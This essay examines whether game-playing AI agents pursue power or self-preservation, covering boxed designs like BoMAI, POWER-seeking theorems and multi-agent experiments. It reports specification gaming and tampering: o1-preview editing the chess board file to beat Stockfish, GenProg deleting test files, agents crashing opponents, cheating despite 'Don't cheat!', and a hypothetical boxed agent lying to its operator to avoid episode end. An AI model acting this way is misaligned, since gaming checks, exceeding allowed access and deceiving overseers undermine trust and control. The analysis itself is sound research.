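Jebari and Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a specialized program can't turn itself into a general agent by becoming more intelligent. They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map makes it easier to reach a destination but doesn't supply a new one. Looking out of the window can confirm or correct a belief that it is raining, but no observation can by itself create a desire for rain. On their account, new desires must come from existing ones or from an outside influence.

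They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behavior in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, once the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, its hunger yields a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire is to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, which can yield a desire to push a particular pawn, but nothing broader. If AlphaZero had the more productive desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. AlphaZero could never come to want paper clips, but a machine that wanted to make paper clips could come to want to beat AlphaZero if that would help it make more of them.

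Jebari and Lundborg apply the distinction to an example from the physicist Max Tegmark. A program guides a character through a maze and earns points when the character saves sheep, but a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark concludes that the program acquires a goal of self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down earns the most points, and that it would not avoid other predators in the maze. Whether that prediction holds depends on the training. A program trained in one maze may have memorized a route, but one trained with many predators in many mazes could well avoid a new predator.

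A published reply to their paper points out that the argument leads to a regress. If a program can only get desires from desires it already has, it is hard to see how it gets its first one. AlphaZero's network starts with random settings and pursues no goal, but after training it plays to win. Training produced that desire by changing the network, and the program did not adopt it as a means to something else. A sufficiently complex training environment might produce much broader desires in the same way.

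Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influences, such as a programmer or natural selection, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as the agent. Their claim can stand if the agent is only the network, because training is then an outside influence, but it is false if the agent also includes the procedure that updates the network, because the new desire then arose inside the agent. A result about the dangers of AI shouldn't depend on this choice, so I think the reply succeeds against their general conclusion.

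Sealing the game makes little difference to AlphaZero's behavior, because training rewarded it only for results on the board and nothing favored behavior aimed at anything else. Its narrowness comes from that training, so a program trained on more varied tasks could be less narrow.

### An agent sealed in a room

The arguments about search spaces and desires both depend on the program being narrow, but Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe an agent with very broad abilities that still has no use for power in the outside world. They call it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and designed it because they expect a capable reinforcement learner to try to take control of its own reward.

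BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. A time limit keeps the episode from lasting forever.

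BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside couldn't increase them. In a causal influence diagram, arrows run from BoMAI's text to the operator, then to the outside world, and then to the rewards of later episodes, but this path never reaches the current episode's rewards. AlphaZero's game-by-game reward has a similar effect, though it was a by-product of building a chess program rather than a deliberate safety measure, as it is in BoMAI.

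BoMAI's harmlessness does not depend on its being incapable or unaware of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over in some episodes to help it explore. The proof assumes that the true account of its environment is among the hypotheses it considers, which makes the agent far too demanding for any real computer. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, says that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it.

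This argument has two gaps. First, BoMAI has to learn that outside power is useless to it, and until then it may believe otherwise. Second, its rewards are stored in computer memory, which someone could alter. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell, and that it could change this number by tricking the operator into starting a process after leaving the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits BoMAI's experience exactly as well as the harmless one.

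Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use to favor the harmless hypothesis. Each extra cell of memory that a hypothesis needs to predict events during an episode reduces its initial weight by a fixed proportion. Hypotheses in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens should need less memory, so BoMAI should come to prefer them. If the dangerous hypotheses always need more memory, a severe enough penalty brings the probability that BoMAI eventually plans with only harmless ones arbitrarily close to 1.

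Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for that "if" is preliminary. In ten simulated control tasks, they found that successful agents for larger environments tended to have wider networks, from 8 units for balancing a pendulum to 1,600 for the hardest walking task. Comparing these tasks is very different from comparing a room with the world around it. They also warn that an agent with a good-looking causal influence diagram won't necessarily behave well.

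The seal doesn't change BoMAI's incentives inside the room. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of the design, one commenter argued that BoMAI would hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. The same commenter imagined an operator asking whether some symptoms call for emergency treatment. BoMAI would answer no even if the truth were yes, because a yes would make the operator leave and end the rewards. Keeping the operator in the room is an instrumental goal, much like staying switched on. The room limits what BoMAI has reason to control, as the rules of chess do for a chess program, but BoMAI still has reason to control what happens inside it.

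### The player and the embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures. Nothing in the game can change how he thinks, and he never has to consider himself as part of it. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, has no fixed input or output channels, and can improve or damage herself.

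The formal case for the second premise treats the agent as Alexei, assuming that it has a fixed list of possible decisions and that the diagram shows everything those decisions can affect. This is a standard simplification. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes a clean separation between agent and environment, with well-defined channels between them, although agents in real life are part of their environments. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships in advance, and that the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

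Even an agent that considers every computable world can think of itself the way Alexei does. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as believing that it interacts with its environment from the outside and that nothing there can overwrite its policy. AIXI could learn that a key controls its reward, but it has no hypothesis in which a key overwrites its policy. Omohundro's robot needs something closer to Emmy's view, because it has to understand that the off switch is connected to the machine that does its thinking.

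A chess program resembles Alexei in how it models the game and Emmy in how it exists. A diagram based on the rules of chess omits the machine running the program, so the missing arrows are guaranteed only for chess itself. For a particular program, an engineer would have to check that no sequence of moves can raise the reward by changing the recorded score, the clock or the operating system. If none can, the second premise holds for that program, and even a perfect maximizer in its place would have no reason to act outside the game.

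## Games whose boundaries leaked

Under the rules of chess, a move changes only the position. But a chess program runs on a computer with limited memory, often alongside other programs, and its moves can affect that computer in ways the rules don't mention. Whether the reply's second premise holds, that a closed game gives the player no access to the world outside it, therefore depends on the machine as well as the rules.

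Several game-playing programs have found an outlet, which is something outside the intended task that an agent could use to raise its reward. Some of these outlets were flaws inside the game, while others led out of it.

### A search that uses up the computer's memory

In an online discussion of goal-directed AI, one participant raised the familiar objection that no chess program had ever killed other processes to get more computing power. Another described a hypothetical way AlphaZero could learn to do so, even though none of its actions refers to other processes. Nobody has reported this happening.

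AlphaZero's search stores the positions it examines in a tree, which grows quickly. Suppose the programmer forgot to limit the tree's size, or limited its depth instead of the number of positions. During a long search, the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system ends a program to free some. It doesn't always end the program that used the memory up. If it ends someone else's, the search can use the freed memory to examine more lines and find better moves.

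This would become a habit only if training connected heavy memory use early in a game with winning later. AlphaZero's network guides the search and learns from the results of games. If a wide search in the opening kills other programs and the rest of the game goes better as a result, training could come to favor wide searches early and deep ones later, and the network would have learned to kill other programs without representing any of them.

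Several of these steps are doubtful. The story's author conceded that AlphaZero's network might register the benefit only as noise, and thought the effect more likely in a variant whose network directly controls how the search tree grows. A program that examines a fixed number of positions per move would gain nothing from extra memory. In self-play, if both copies of the program run on the same computer, the freed memory helps both, so neither wins more often.

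The objector replied that the story depends on how engineers wrote the search and how the operating system manages memory, not on whether the program seeks goals. A memory limit would prevent the problem, and a programmer could add or forget one regardless of how many theorems about maximizers they knew. This is a good answer to anyone who cites the story in support of Omohundro, but it doesn't help the second premise, because the same details then decide whether the game is closed.

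### Distant moves in tic-tac-toe

A program in a student competition exploited its opponents' memory. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of computer evolution producing results that surprised the researchers. In one account, students in a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most entries searched ahead, but one was a neural network that a student had evolved by repeatedly keeping and varying the networks that did well.

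The network could output a very wide range of coordinates, so it could place a mark extremely far from the others. It evolved to make such a move right away, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

The move was legal because the board had no edge, yet it disabled software outside the game. The second premise is therefore false for this tournament, although five-in-a-row on paper is as closed as chess. But the case is weak evidence of instrumental goal pursuit. The network received a board and returned a move, and nothing in the account suggests that it represented memory or crashes. Evolution kept the networks that won, and the encoding happened to make the winning move easy to produce. If the opponent had been certain to crash anyway, the network would presumably have made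 the same move, whereas an agent that played it to cause the crash would no longer have had that reason to play it.

Lehman and colleagues collected another account, in which a program tampered with its score. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, rated each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. An agent trying to outscore the other candidates would have had no reason to raise their scores too.

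### A paused game of Tetris

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy released a program that learned to play Nintendo games. It analyzed a recording of a person playing, picked out values in the game's memory that rose as the player made progress, and then tried button presses in a simulated console to see which raised those values. It played Tetris badly. When the pieces had almost reached the top of the screen and the next one would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

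Murphy's program is a more plausible example of pursuing a means to an end than the tic-tac-toe network. It compared possible futures and paused because every other available future ended in a loss. If the game had been certain to continue, pausing would have offered no advantage. The program therefore paused to avoid losing, at least in the sense that a chess program captures a queen to win.

Pausing is also one of the game's own controls, so Murphy's program did not act outside the game. The program only partly resembles Omohundro's robot guarding its off switch, because it avoided a loss by giving up any further play.

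### Dying for points in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player's character jumps between platforms while enemies chase it. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method to train networks to play it. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each copy play, ranked the copies only by final score, and averaged the changes in the top 50 to produce the next network.

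One resulting agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn another, so it could repeat the cycle. Lehman and colleagues instead describe the behavior as exploiting a bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. In both accounts, the agent had no net loss of lives.

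This counts against the claim that every agent has a drive for self-preservation. The researchers had let each episode continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. If they had ended it at the first death, the trick wouldn't have helped the agent. Survival mattered only under some scoring arrangements, and the agent's behavior followed the score. A defender of Omohundro can point out that the character's death didn't shut down the agent, which went on playing and collecting points. Losing a life was more like sacrificing a chess piece to gain an advantage.

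Agents in another game, Seaquest, died without any such benefit. Most of them dove to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right, occasionally hitting an enemy, until they ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues regard this as a mediocre strategy that the agents learned easily and then couldn't improve on. Staying alive would have helped these agents score, and they could observe and influence everything that mattered in the game, yet they didn't learn to preserve themselves.

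A second Q*bert agent found a bug that, according to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers hadn't known about. It completed the first level and then jumped around, apparently at random. The game stayed on that level, made the platforms blink, and awarded close to a million points before time ran out. The best previous score had been around 24,000.

The agent couldn't use the bug reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network thirty times, varying only the first moments of the game, and it scored low in 22 of the runs. An agent that knew what triggered the bonus and was trying to get it would have adjusted its route when the start changed. Its behavior looks much more like a habit that training reinforced after the agent triggered the bonus by chance. The jumping agent is harder to judge, because it timed its jumps to the enemy's position. To find out whether it died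 in order to gain points, someone would have to remove the reward for the kill and see whether it stopped jumping.

### Glitches that training never finds

Trial and error could find all of these outlets. The tic-tac-toe player needed only one strange move, and the Q*bert agent received its points soon after each jump. Alex Turner, who argues that trained agents don't generally pursue reward, describes a harder case in which AlphaStar could trigger a glitch worth a million points of reward by performing 300 precise actions in a row. Training adjusts a policy using the games the agent has played, so if none of them contains that sequence, training can't reinforce it, however large the reward.

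If the steps are independent and none of them earns anything by itself, then

probability of completing the sequence = (probability of the right action at each step)^300.

Even an agent that took the right action 90% of the time at each step would complete the sequence in only about 2 of every 100 trillion attempts. With small rewards along the way, training could instead build up the sequence piece by piece.

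More training might not solve the problem either. As a policy settles on strategies that already work, it tries unusual actions less often. Suppose the chance of finding the glitch is 1 in 1,000 in the first batch of games and halves with each later batch. Even with unlimited training, the total chance is only about 2 in 1,000.

Turner's example is imaginary, and nobody has shown that AlphaStar had such a glitch. The example still matters for the argument from silence, because a program could have had an outlet throughout its training and never found it. The fact that a program never used an outlet in play therefore doesn't prove that the game was closed. The example also counts against calling such programs maximizers without qualification, since a perfect maximizer that knew about the glitch would perform all 300 actions.

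The argument applies to agents that can discover an outlet only by trying it. An agent that already knows how files and programs work can find one by reasoning on its first attempt.

### Chess with a command line

Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, tested agents of that kind in early 2025. It told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, which plays far better than any of them. Morris (2025) explains in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. The shell could also read and change files, including the ones that ran the game.

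According to TIME, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models between January 10 and February 13. Only two models tried to tamper with the game without a hint from the researchers. OpenAI's o1-preview tried in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and two older models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tampered only after a hint. OpenAI's newer models o1 and o3-mini never tampered. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the hint as an explicit statement that normal play would not succeed, and adds that o3, a later OpenAI model, also tampered without one.

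In one game, o1-preview was losing and wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded the position, giving itself such an advantage that Stockfish resigned. Other attempts involved overwriting the game's scripts or running Stockfish to choose the model's own moves. The edit makes sense only as a step toward winning, even though written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acts. The model also found this method without needing thousands of practice games. This is much better evidence of pursuing a means outside the game than anything in the Atari or tic-tac-toe cases.

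The tampering rates are less certain than the tampering itself. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, called them approximate because companies change their models without announcing it. o1-preview tampered more often in early tests, but its rate later dropped, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, and the researchers then left the early tests out of the final figures. R1's rate may be too low because heavy demand for the model at the time limited how long the researchers could let it think.

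### How much the prompt explains

The Decoder reported that o1-preview manipulated the game in all five of Palisade's early runs. It said the researchers suspected this was because their prompt told the model to win against a "powerful" chess engine. That word may have suggested to the model that ordinary play was hopeless.

López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that the biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to calling the behavior cheating. Bergstrom considered the word anthropomorphic because researchers had given a model a task and it had solved that task with the moves available to it, which included rewriting the board. López adds that the result would indicate a real problem if researchers had told the models to follow the rules and they still hadn't.

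Bergstrom is right that "win" is ambiguous and that the test can't show whether o1-preview knowingly broke a rule. But Omohundro's prediction doesn't require rule-breaking, and a model that takes "win" literally and edits the board fits that prediction well.

In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) measured how strongly the prompt's wording matters. He gave o1, o3-mini and R1 a description of a tic-tac-toe game in which the opponent threatened to complete two diagonals and the model could block only one. The description included the game's files and a command for editing them, and each model stated its next action. With no system prompt (a standing instruction that sets a model's role), none of the models chose to edit a file. When the system prompt described an agent that always finds a creative way to win, they chose to edit one 77.3% of the time.

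Another of Malmqvist's prompts described an agent that never considers a losing move. With this prompt, the models rarely edited anything but left the session between 51% and 66% of the time, much as Murphy's program had paused Tetris. The files didn't exist and no command ran, so these figures show what models propose, not what they would do with a real shell. Listing the edit command among six possible actions may also have suggested editing to them.

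Later models still use such outlets, and the prompt's wording still affects how often they do. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, repeated a newer chess test in which an agent plays Stockfish, without being told its opponent's name, on a computer where it can also reach a chess engine. The original prompt said the researchers wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to its chess ability "with other players" and ran twenty games with each version. GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 18 games with the original sentence and 3 with the new one. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 6 games with the original and none with the new one.

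Phan and colleagues attribute the drop to removing an obviously impossible demand. The new sentence may also have made it clearer that the agent should do its own thinking, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a hopeless task from that of an unclear one. The opponent was equally strong in both versions, but the model's understanding of the assignment changed. This has no counterpart in AlphaZero, because a sentence can't alter its reward function.

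Phan and colleagues also built chess and Go games in which the agent starts from a favorable position against another language model, so it has a realistic chance of winning by playing well. The share of games with a cheating attempt ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100% for Grok 4.7, so some models try to cheat even when their position isn't hopeless. When the chess prompt included the words "Don't cheat!", GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did not try to cheat, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still tried in 87% of games. This result meets López's condition for a real problem, at least for that model.

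### The same game, with access and knowledge

AlphaZero and o1-preview both played chess, but only o1-preview interfered with the software, so the rules of chess can't explain the difference. Unlike AlphaZero, o1-preview could type commands and had learned from text about files, programs and Stockfish.

In *Game Arena* (2026), by contrast, language models may know how to edit a file that stores a chess position, but the interface gives them no way to do it. Each model receives the position and the moves so far, and returns one move as text. The software rejects illegal moves, and a model that fails four times loses the game.

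| Player | Way to affect software outside the game | Knowledge of computers | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None known | None | Played legal moves |
| Evolved tic-tac-toe network | Very distant moves | None | Crashed opponents |
| Language models in *Game Arena* | None through the interface | Yes | Submitted moves |
| o1-preview with a shell | Typed commands | Yes | Tried to tamper in 37% of trials |

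In tic-tac-toe, access was enough without knowledge because the way out of the game was one move away and evolution could find it by chance. A system with knowledge can use longer routes, such as finding the right file, working out its format and writing a winning position into it. But it won't necessarily use them. Both o1 and o3-mini had the same shell access as o1-preview and did not tamper with the game.

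Training also differs. Developers trained o1-preview and R1 by trial and error on many kinds of difficult problems. Ladish thinks rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them to be "relentless". If so, giving AlphaZero a shell and a description of its computer would not have produced the same behavior, because its training rewarded only results on the board. Palisade's study can't isolate the effect of training, because the models it tested also differ from AlphaZero in access and knowledge.

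## Instrumental behavior within the rules of a game

The predicted behavior could occur inside a game, though the reply's first premise places it outside, among real off switches and other people's computers. Games contain similar things. StarCraft has minerals to gather, Pac-Man has a life to lose, and in 2017 researchers at DeepMind put an off switch on a game board. A program that gathered resources or kept itself running because doing so helps with almost any goal would fit Omohundro's prediction.

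Some of the evidence comes from theorems that count how many possible goals favor a move that keeps a player alive. The rest comes from experiments in which agents learned to take their rivals' tools or knock those rivals out of the game.

### Counting goals at a fork

Before Alex Turner argued that trained agents don't generally pursue reward, he worked on a formal version of Bostrom's thesis. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) quantified the phrase "a wide range of final goals" by keeping a game's rules, discarding its scoring, and counting the reward functions for which a given move would be best.

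In a simple game, an agent at a fork can go left to a single final state or right to a junction from which it can choose any of three final states. It stays forever in the final state it reaches, and it cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four final states has a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and a tie has probability zero. An agent that plays perfectly therefore goes right for three quarters of reward functions, although none of them rewards having a choice.

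Turner and colleagues define the ability to achieve a range of goals as POWER, written in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is a state and R is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its value. V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, since the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

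Suppose each final state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent on the left branch can reach only one final state, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. At the junction on the right, the agent can pick the best of three final states, so its POWER is the average of the highest of three draws, 3/4. With n final states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1).

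The share of reward functions that favor turning right and the POWER of the junction on the right are both 3/4, but for different reasons. The share would be 3/4 for any continuous distribution, while the POWER depends on rewards being evenly spread. If the left branch had two final states, the share would fall to 3/5, but the POWER would stay the same.

Rewards in real games are not independent random numbers, and the theorems don't require them to be. For any list of rewards, we can consider every way of reassigning them to the states. If the four final states are worth 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order, there are 24 possible orders. The 10 is on the left in six of them and on the right in eighteen. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one side's options contain a copy of the other side's, at least as many reassignments favor the larger side as the smaller one.

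Turner and colleagues apply this kind of argument to Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze while ghosts give chase. They consider a position where stepping left means death, and they treat "game over" as a final state that the player can never leave. Other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. For most reward functions, a player who maximizes average reward over an unlimited future doesn't step left. The proof doesn't use Pac-Man's usual scoring. Staying alive in the game is therefore a convergent instrumental goal, and it has nothing to do with the machine that runs the game.

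The proof assumes perfect play, a finite number of states and a player who can see the whole state of the game. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and ordinary chess contains one. Checkmate ends the game and rules out every other final position, so a player with an arbitrary goal would usually avoid it, but a perfect player rewarded for winning has no reason to.

### Games in which no move keeps more options open

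The right branch of the fork is best for more reward functions because it leads to more final states. Some games have no such imbalance. Suppose a game always lasts ten moves, every position offers three moves, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. The game has 3^10 = 59,049 final positions, and each opening move leads to 19,683 of them. If the final positions have independent random rewards, each opening move is best for a third of reward functions. No position in this game is worth reaching for most goals, however intelligent the player is.

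Pac-Man becomes a game like this if we describe its state as including a log of every joystick press, and the log continues after Pac-Man dies. Every sequence of presses then leads to a different state, so a reward function that can depend on the log can reward any sequence, including one that sends Pac-Man straight into a ghost. The ghosts are as deadly as before, but across all such reward functions there is no longer a tendency to survive.

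Hardly anybody wants an agent to produce a particular list of joystick presses, so we can reasonably consider only reward functions that ignore the log. The tendency to survive then returns. Which means are convergent therefore depends on which goals we count as well as on the rules of the game. A different restriction can remove the tendency again. If rewards can depend only on whether Pac-Man is alive, as many reward functions favor death as survival, because swapping the two values turns a function that favors one into a function that favors the other.

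In StarCraft, whether an action is instrumentally useful depends on the goal and the starting position. Gathering minerals serves many goals, but it would hurt an agent rewarded for having as few minerals as possible at the end of a single-player game. With the usual starting supply, that agent can spend everything on a unit or two. With an enormous starting supply, it might have to build factories first to spend fast enough. If an opponent could interfere with the spending, defeating that opponent might help too.

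One route can have more POWER than another yet be worse for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a choice among three final states and a more direct route leads to two of those states. With evenly spread rewards, the first route has a POWER of 3/4 and the direct route 2/3. But the direct route is best for two thirds of reward functions, because it usually reaches the most rewarding final state without the detour needed to keep the third option open.

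### From perfect players to trained ones

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of perfect play in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision-making method retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For a training method, the relevant setting is the reward function. Suppose one particular swap of rewards makes the method favor outcomes in set B whenever it had favored outcomes in set A. Then at least as many reassignments of the rewards favor B as favor A. If n different swaps do this and never produce the same result, at least n times as many reassignments favor B as favor A.

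Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer avoids deadly traps and collects items in a series of rooms. Rewards are so rare that the deep Q-network (DQN), an early method for training neural networks to play Atari games, never learned to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a different reward that depends only on the items the explorer holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword is a few rooms away.

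DQN stays in the first room whatever the items are worth, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. Another training method might be able to explore three more rooms. If its agent stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect methods that explore better to be easier to retarget, and therefore to produce agents that leave the room for a larger share of reward functions, though they describe parts of this argument as semi-formal or speculative.

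Leaving the room counts as seeking power here because many more final screens are possible outside it. But a procedure that picked a possible final screen at random and then steered toward it would usually leave too, without preferring any screen to another. The result therefore applies to many more kinds of agent than the earlier theorem, so seeing an agent leave the room isn't enough to conclude that it is a maximizer.

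Turner and Tadepalli point out that rewards outside the room can't influence an agent that never leaves it. Similarly, engineers could retrain AlphaZero to lose at chess by reversing its reward, but they couldn't train it to protect a computer that its moves can't affect. Turner and Tadepalli say the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions. That explanation applies to an agent that can't find an existing way out, but not to one in a sealed game, where there is no way out.

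### Sheep, shuffled rewards and trade-offs

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems don't support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. Two of his objections also apply to games. One replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter and move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there.

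A programmer could make dying in Pac-Man keep more options open than living by adding ten thousand screens of sheep that only a dead player can visit. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but would then have to accept that adding screens can remove the tendency to survive. The defender could instead answer that any sensible player would regard all the sheep screens as much the same. But then the argument depends on which states differ in ways worth caring about, and counting states is not enough.

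Thorstad is right that the count needs this extra judgment, but in a game it is often easy to make. Designers are more likely to reward a cleared level differently from a failed one than to reward two screens of sheep differently. The argument about Pac-Man still holds if we count only differences like the one between clearing and failing a level, but it then depends on an assumption about designers as well as on the rules.

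Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about how a particular agent will behave by shuffling its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those outcomes would make him a robber, but it would be odd to call him lucky not to be one, because he could not easily have had the swapped values. Likewise, AlphaZero's designers chose its reward because they wanted it to win. Most other rewards would favor prolonging the game, but we can't infer from this how likely AlphaZero is to do so. This is a good reason not to use the theorem to predict what one program will do. We can still use it to describe a game, by identifying the means that would serve many goals if someone trained agents to pursue them.

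Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but finds that the claim often predicts little. On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about everything it could from the other position, with the same probabilities, plus something else. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. But most choices involve trade-offs, so neither position has more power in this sense.

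A version of his proof with four possible outcomes shows the problem. Under option A, the agent rules out one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. Under option B, it picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each. If three outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and the fourth is worth 0, its expected value is 1 under option A and 5/6 under option B. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, its expected value is 1/3 under option A and 1/2 under option B. Option A is better for an agent that only needs to avoid the worst outcome, while option B is better for one that needs a particular outcome. We can't say which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing how many of the outcomes it values.

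Most chess moves open some possibilities and close others. A pawn can never move backward, so every pawn move permanently gives something up. Exchanging queens removes some dangers and some chances to attack. The claim that power is useful for most goals has little bearing on such moves. It applies much more to choices where one option leaves far more possibilities open than the other, such as whether Pac-Man steps toward the ghost.

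Tarsney also expects the claim to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Within a StarCraft match, a player who has crippled the opponent comes close to having such power. That player can win at once, prolong the match or fill the map with buildings, so crippling the opponent would serve many different goals.

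Whether one player's power comes at another's expense depends on what the players want and whether they will give way. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when players want different things and refuse to give way, one can get what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

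### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured this kind of conflict in a 31-cell maze with two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They drew many pairs of independent reward functions, one for each agent. They trained the human agent first, then froze its policies and trained the AI agent against them. Finally, they calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions.

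When one agent had more POWER, the other tended to have less, even though their goals were unrelated. For far-sighted agents, with a discount rate of 0.99, the correlation was about −0.32. Harris and simonsdsuo then added a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, and the correlation fell to about −0.45. The AI agent had the most POWER when it was positioned to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

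For short-sighted agents, with a discount rate of 0.1, the same rule weakened the conflict from about −0.54 to −0.45. Both agents had fewer immediate moves when side by side, so both did better by keeping apart. Blocking the corridor became advantageous fairly abruptly at discount rates somewhere above 0.9, which suggests that an agent benefits from trapping a rival only if it gives enough weight to the distant future.

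None of the reward functions specified trapping another agent as a goal. The opportunity to do so arose from the walls and the rule against sharing a cell. Trapping was also useful for many goals, since POWER is an average over reward functions. Most experiments with games can't show this because they train agents on only one reward function. But the experiment measures the value of each position and doesn't show an agent with a particular goal going out of its way to reach the blocking position, so we can't tell from it whether an agent would do so by planning or by habit.

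### Apples and a beam

An earlier DeepMind experiment did observe what agents do to a rival. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed number of frames. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to get more apples.

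Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, which estimated the value of eight possible actions from what the agent could see. Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps under various settings and measured how often they used the beam while both agents were in play. Agents used it more often when apples grew back more slowly or a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when the rate of beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

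Removing a rival gains an agent more apples only when apples are scarce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the orchard produces 0.4 apples per frame and either agent could collect them all alone. If they share equally, each gets 0.2 per frame. Removing the rival for 25 frames gains an agent 0.2 × 25 = 5 apples. If aiming and firing take 5 frames, the agent gives up 1 apple. If apples are instead so plentiful that both agents already collect them as fast as they can move, removing the rival gains nothing, and the agent still loses the apples it could have collected while aiming and firing.

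Leibo and colleagues also played aggressive policies against peaceful ones and found that the rewards formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent did better by being aggressive, whatever its rival did, but two aggressive agents did worse than two peaceful ones.

The designers gave the agents a beam that removes rivals, so the agents learned to use an action the game already provided. Removing a competitor would also help with many other goals that depend on scarce apples or space, but every agent in the experiment had the same goal. A learned heuristic explains the results about as well as planning does. Each policy was trained under one setting, so the link between scarcity and beam use comes from comparing agents with different training. An agent trained where apples were scarce might have learned to fire whenever a rival came into view, without representing what would happen once the rival was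 gone.

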